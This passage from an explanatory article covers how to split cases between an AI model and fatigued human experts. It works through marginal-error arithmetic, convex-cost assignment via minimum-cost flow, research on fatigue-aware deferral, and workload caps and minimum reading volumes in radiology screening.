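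Losing the easy cases may itself affect reviewers' accuracy. *Radiologist burnout* argues that the many normal images in screening help radiologists recalibrate and remember what normal anatomy looks like. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. Hard cases could also tire people faster, so 50 deferred cases in a day may be more demanding than 50 ordinary ones.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model by Wolfe and colleagues in which, when targets are rare, people can recognise them as well as when they are common, but stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that something similar happens during a long session of mammograms. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it, because they didn't vary the share of women with cancer.

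Deferral can raise or lower that share. In the simulated fraud data, the alert model made fraud about ten times more common among the cases analysts reviewed than among all applications. If the bank then started to reject the most suspicious applications automatically, fraud would become rarer among the remaining alerts. Analysts could reasonably want stronger evidence before calling an application fraudulent, since more of the suspicious-looking applicants would be honest. This becomes harmful if they overreact or give too little weight to the cost of a missed fraud. Airports routinely add images of simulated threats to the ones their screeners check, and a bank could do the same with known frauds, though this would take some review time.

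### Why the saving peaks at 50 cases

Suppose that an expert who takes $n$ cases in a day has an error rate of $0.05 + 0.001n$ on all of them, and the model errs on 15% of cases. Every error costs the same. The expected number of errors avoided by giving the expert $n$ cases is

$$S(n) = 0.15n - n(0.05 + 0.001n) = 0.1n - 0.001n^2.$$

| Cases given to the expert | Expert's error rate | Errors avoided |
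|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5% | 1.875 |
| 50 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 75 | 12.5% | 1.875 |
| 100 | 15% | 0 |

A manager who kept adding cases for as long as the expert was more accurate than the model would end up at 100 cases, where their error rates are equal and using the expert has no benefit. The right comparison is between the model's error rate and the marginal error, the number of errors that one more case adds to the expert's total. The total is $0.05n + 0.001n^2$, so the marginal error is $0.05 + 0.002n$, which reaches the model's rate of 0.15 at 50 cases.

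The 51st case shows why. The expert would err on it 10.1% of the time, compared with 15% for the model. But taking it also raises the expert's error rate on each of the other 50 cases by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.05 expected errors. Giving the case to the expert therefore adds 0.151 expected errors in total, slightly more than the 0.15 from leaving it with the model. The extra 0.05 works like a capacity price, except that it comes from the case's effect on the other cases, not from a fixed limit on the expert's workload.

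The answer depends on whether the formula gives the error rate for all the day's cases or only for the $n$th. Hurrying can affect every case, as in this example, while fatigue may affect only the later ones. If $0.05 + 0.001n$ were the chance of error on the $n$th case alone, an extra case would not make errors on earlier ones more likely, and the saving would keep growing until about the 100th case. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its data show the average error for a whole shift or the error at each point in the shift.

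Ivanovic and colleagues report average error rates for shifts grouped into bands by number of scans. Going from 15 scans, near the middle of the lowest band, to 24, the middle of the next, would raise expected errors per shift from about 0.020 to 0.045. The 9 extra scans would add errors at a rate of 2.8 per 1,000, compared with the higher band's average of 1.88 per 1,000. The difference between these two bands was not statistically significant, so this example illustrates the calculation but is not a reliable estimate.

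### Assigning cases when costs depend on workload

The linear program for a batch multiplies each $x_{ij}$ by a fixed cost $c_{ij}$. If an expert's error rate depends on how many cases they have, the cost of giving Ana case 1 depends on whether she also gets cases 2 and 3. The total then contains products such as $x_{1j}x_{2j}$, which make it nonlinear and can make the problem very hard to solve.

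A simple form returns when workload adds the same cost to each of an expert's cases. The total can then be written as

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} + \sum_j f_j(n_j), \qquad n_j = \sum_i x_{ij},$$

where $f_j(n_j)$ is the extra cost from expert $j$'s workload. In the 50-case example, $f(n) = 0.001n^2$. This function is convex, which means that each additional case adds at least as much cost as the one before.

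Minimum-cost flow can handle convex costs if each expert has many outgoing links that can each carry one case, instead of a single link. The $k$th link costs $f_j(k) - f_j(k-1)$, so in the example the links cost 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on. The minimum-cost flow fills the low-cost links first, so their costs add up to the right total. All the capacities are whole numbers, so there is still an optimal solution that doesn't split any case.

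Suppose 60 similar cases arrive. Ana's error rate is $0.05 + 0.001n$ and Ben's is $0.08 + 0.0005n$, so Ben starts out less accurate but his accuracy falls more slowly.

| Cases for Ana and Ben | Ana's error rate | Ben's error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 11% | – | 6.6 |
| 40 and 20 | 9% | 9% | 5.4 |
| 30 and 30 | 8% | 9.5% | 5.25 |

An even split is best because both reviewers' marginal errors are then 0.11. Ana is still more accurate than Ben at that split, but moving cases to her until their error rates matched would make the team less accurate.

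This method fails if the damage from workload depends on what is at stake. Rushing a reviewer with ten large loans causes a greater loss than rushing one with ten small ones, so the loss depends on which cases are assigned together as well as how many there are. The method also fails if reviewers need to warm up. Their first cases then add more loss than the next few, and the flow would use the later links, where the added loss is lower, and skip the earlier ones. The mammogram readers' high rate of false alarms at the start of a session suggests that reviewers may need to warm up.

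With one such expert, an organisation can try every possible workload as an exact quota, solve the ordinary assignment problem each time and keep the best result. For workloads from 0 to 100, that means solving the problem 101 times. With five such experts, there would be more than 10 billion combinations of workloads to try.

### Tracking accuracy during the day

A system that assigns cases one at a time can respond to changes in an expert's accuracy as they happen. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents one that counts the cases it has already given the expert. It learns by trial and error on simulated experts, whose accuracy rises briefly and then declines, and it balances the benefit of deferring each case to the expert against the loss of accuracy on later ones.

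On a set of everyday photographs, the method beat the best competing method by 0.8 points when the experts barely tired and by 5 points when they tired quickly, measured by average accuracy across different shares of human work. The method's value therefore depends on how quickly real reviewers tire. The researchers checked their simulation against an older mammography study in which detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but the much larger study in England found no such fall.

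In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) instead let the system infer the expert's current accuracy from the time and the outcomes of earlier deferred cases. When they replayed 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled photographs, accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could have been chance. In simulations, removing all feedback on past answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so the system had mostly learned when in a session each person's accuracy would fall.

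These simulated experts got worse over time whether or not they received cases, so sending them fewer could not prevent the decline. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers, and they suggest deferring a case occasionally to check.

### Where to set the cap, and the risk of too few cases

Existing limits on radiologists' work are mostly fixed numbers. Ivanovic and colleagues cite British guidance of up to six CT or MRI scans an hour and Japanese guidance of up to four, or 54 and 36 in a nine-hour shift. They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 per shift, based on error rates in their own data.

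The researchers arrived at that recommendation by searching for the cut-offs that best divided their data. Such a search would return a cut-off even if errors rose steadily with volume, so the recommendation doesn't show that accuracy drops at a particular point. Measuring a separate limit for each person would be even harder. At the hospital's overall rate of 2.36 detected errors per 1,000 scans, a radiologist who read 6,000 scans a year would have about 14 errors on record, too few to show where that person's accuracy starts to fall. Keeping error records for each person also makes it easier to monitor individual workers, a risk that Mou and colleagues raise.

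Even perfect measurements would not give one safe number, because the best workload depends on who would otherwise decide the extra cases. In the 50-case example, the expert's best workload would fall to 25 if the model improved to a 10% error rate, and rise to 100 if the error rate were 25%. A contract can't be renegotiated every time a model is updated, and it has other purposes, such as protecting staff from exhaustion and giving them predictable hours. It makes more sense to treat the contractual workload as a ceiling and let the assignment system set a lower one when the marginal error justifies it.

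But a better model could keep lowering that workload until experts get too little practice. England's breast screening programme guards against this by requiring readers to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. The rule isn't evidence of how quickly skill declines below that number, but automation could make it harder to meet. If readings fell by 44%, as they did in the Swedish trial, a reader who examines 8,000 women's mammograms a year would be left with about 4,500.

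An assignment that minimises today's errors doesn't account for this risk, because the loss of skill appears only in later months. A minimum workload can prevent that loss, and the minimum can be set for a whole year even if the cap is daily. A reader with a target of 5,000 readings a year would average about 23 a day over 220 working days, and could meet it with some busy days and some quiet ones.
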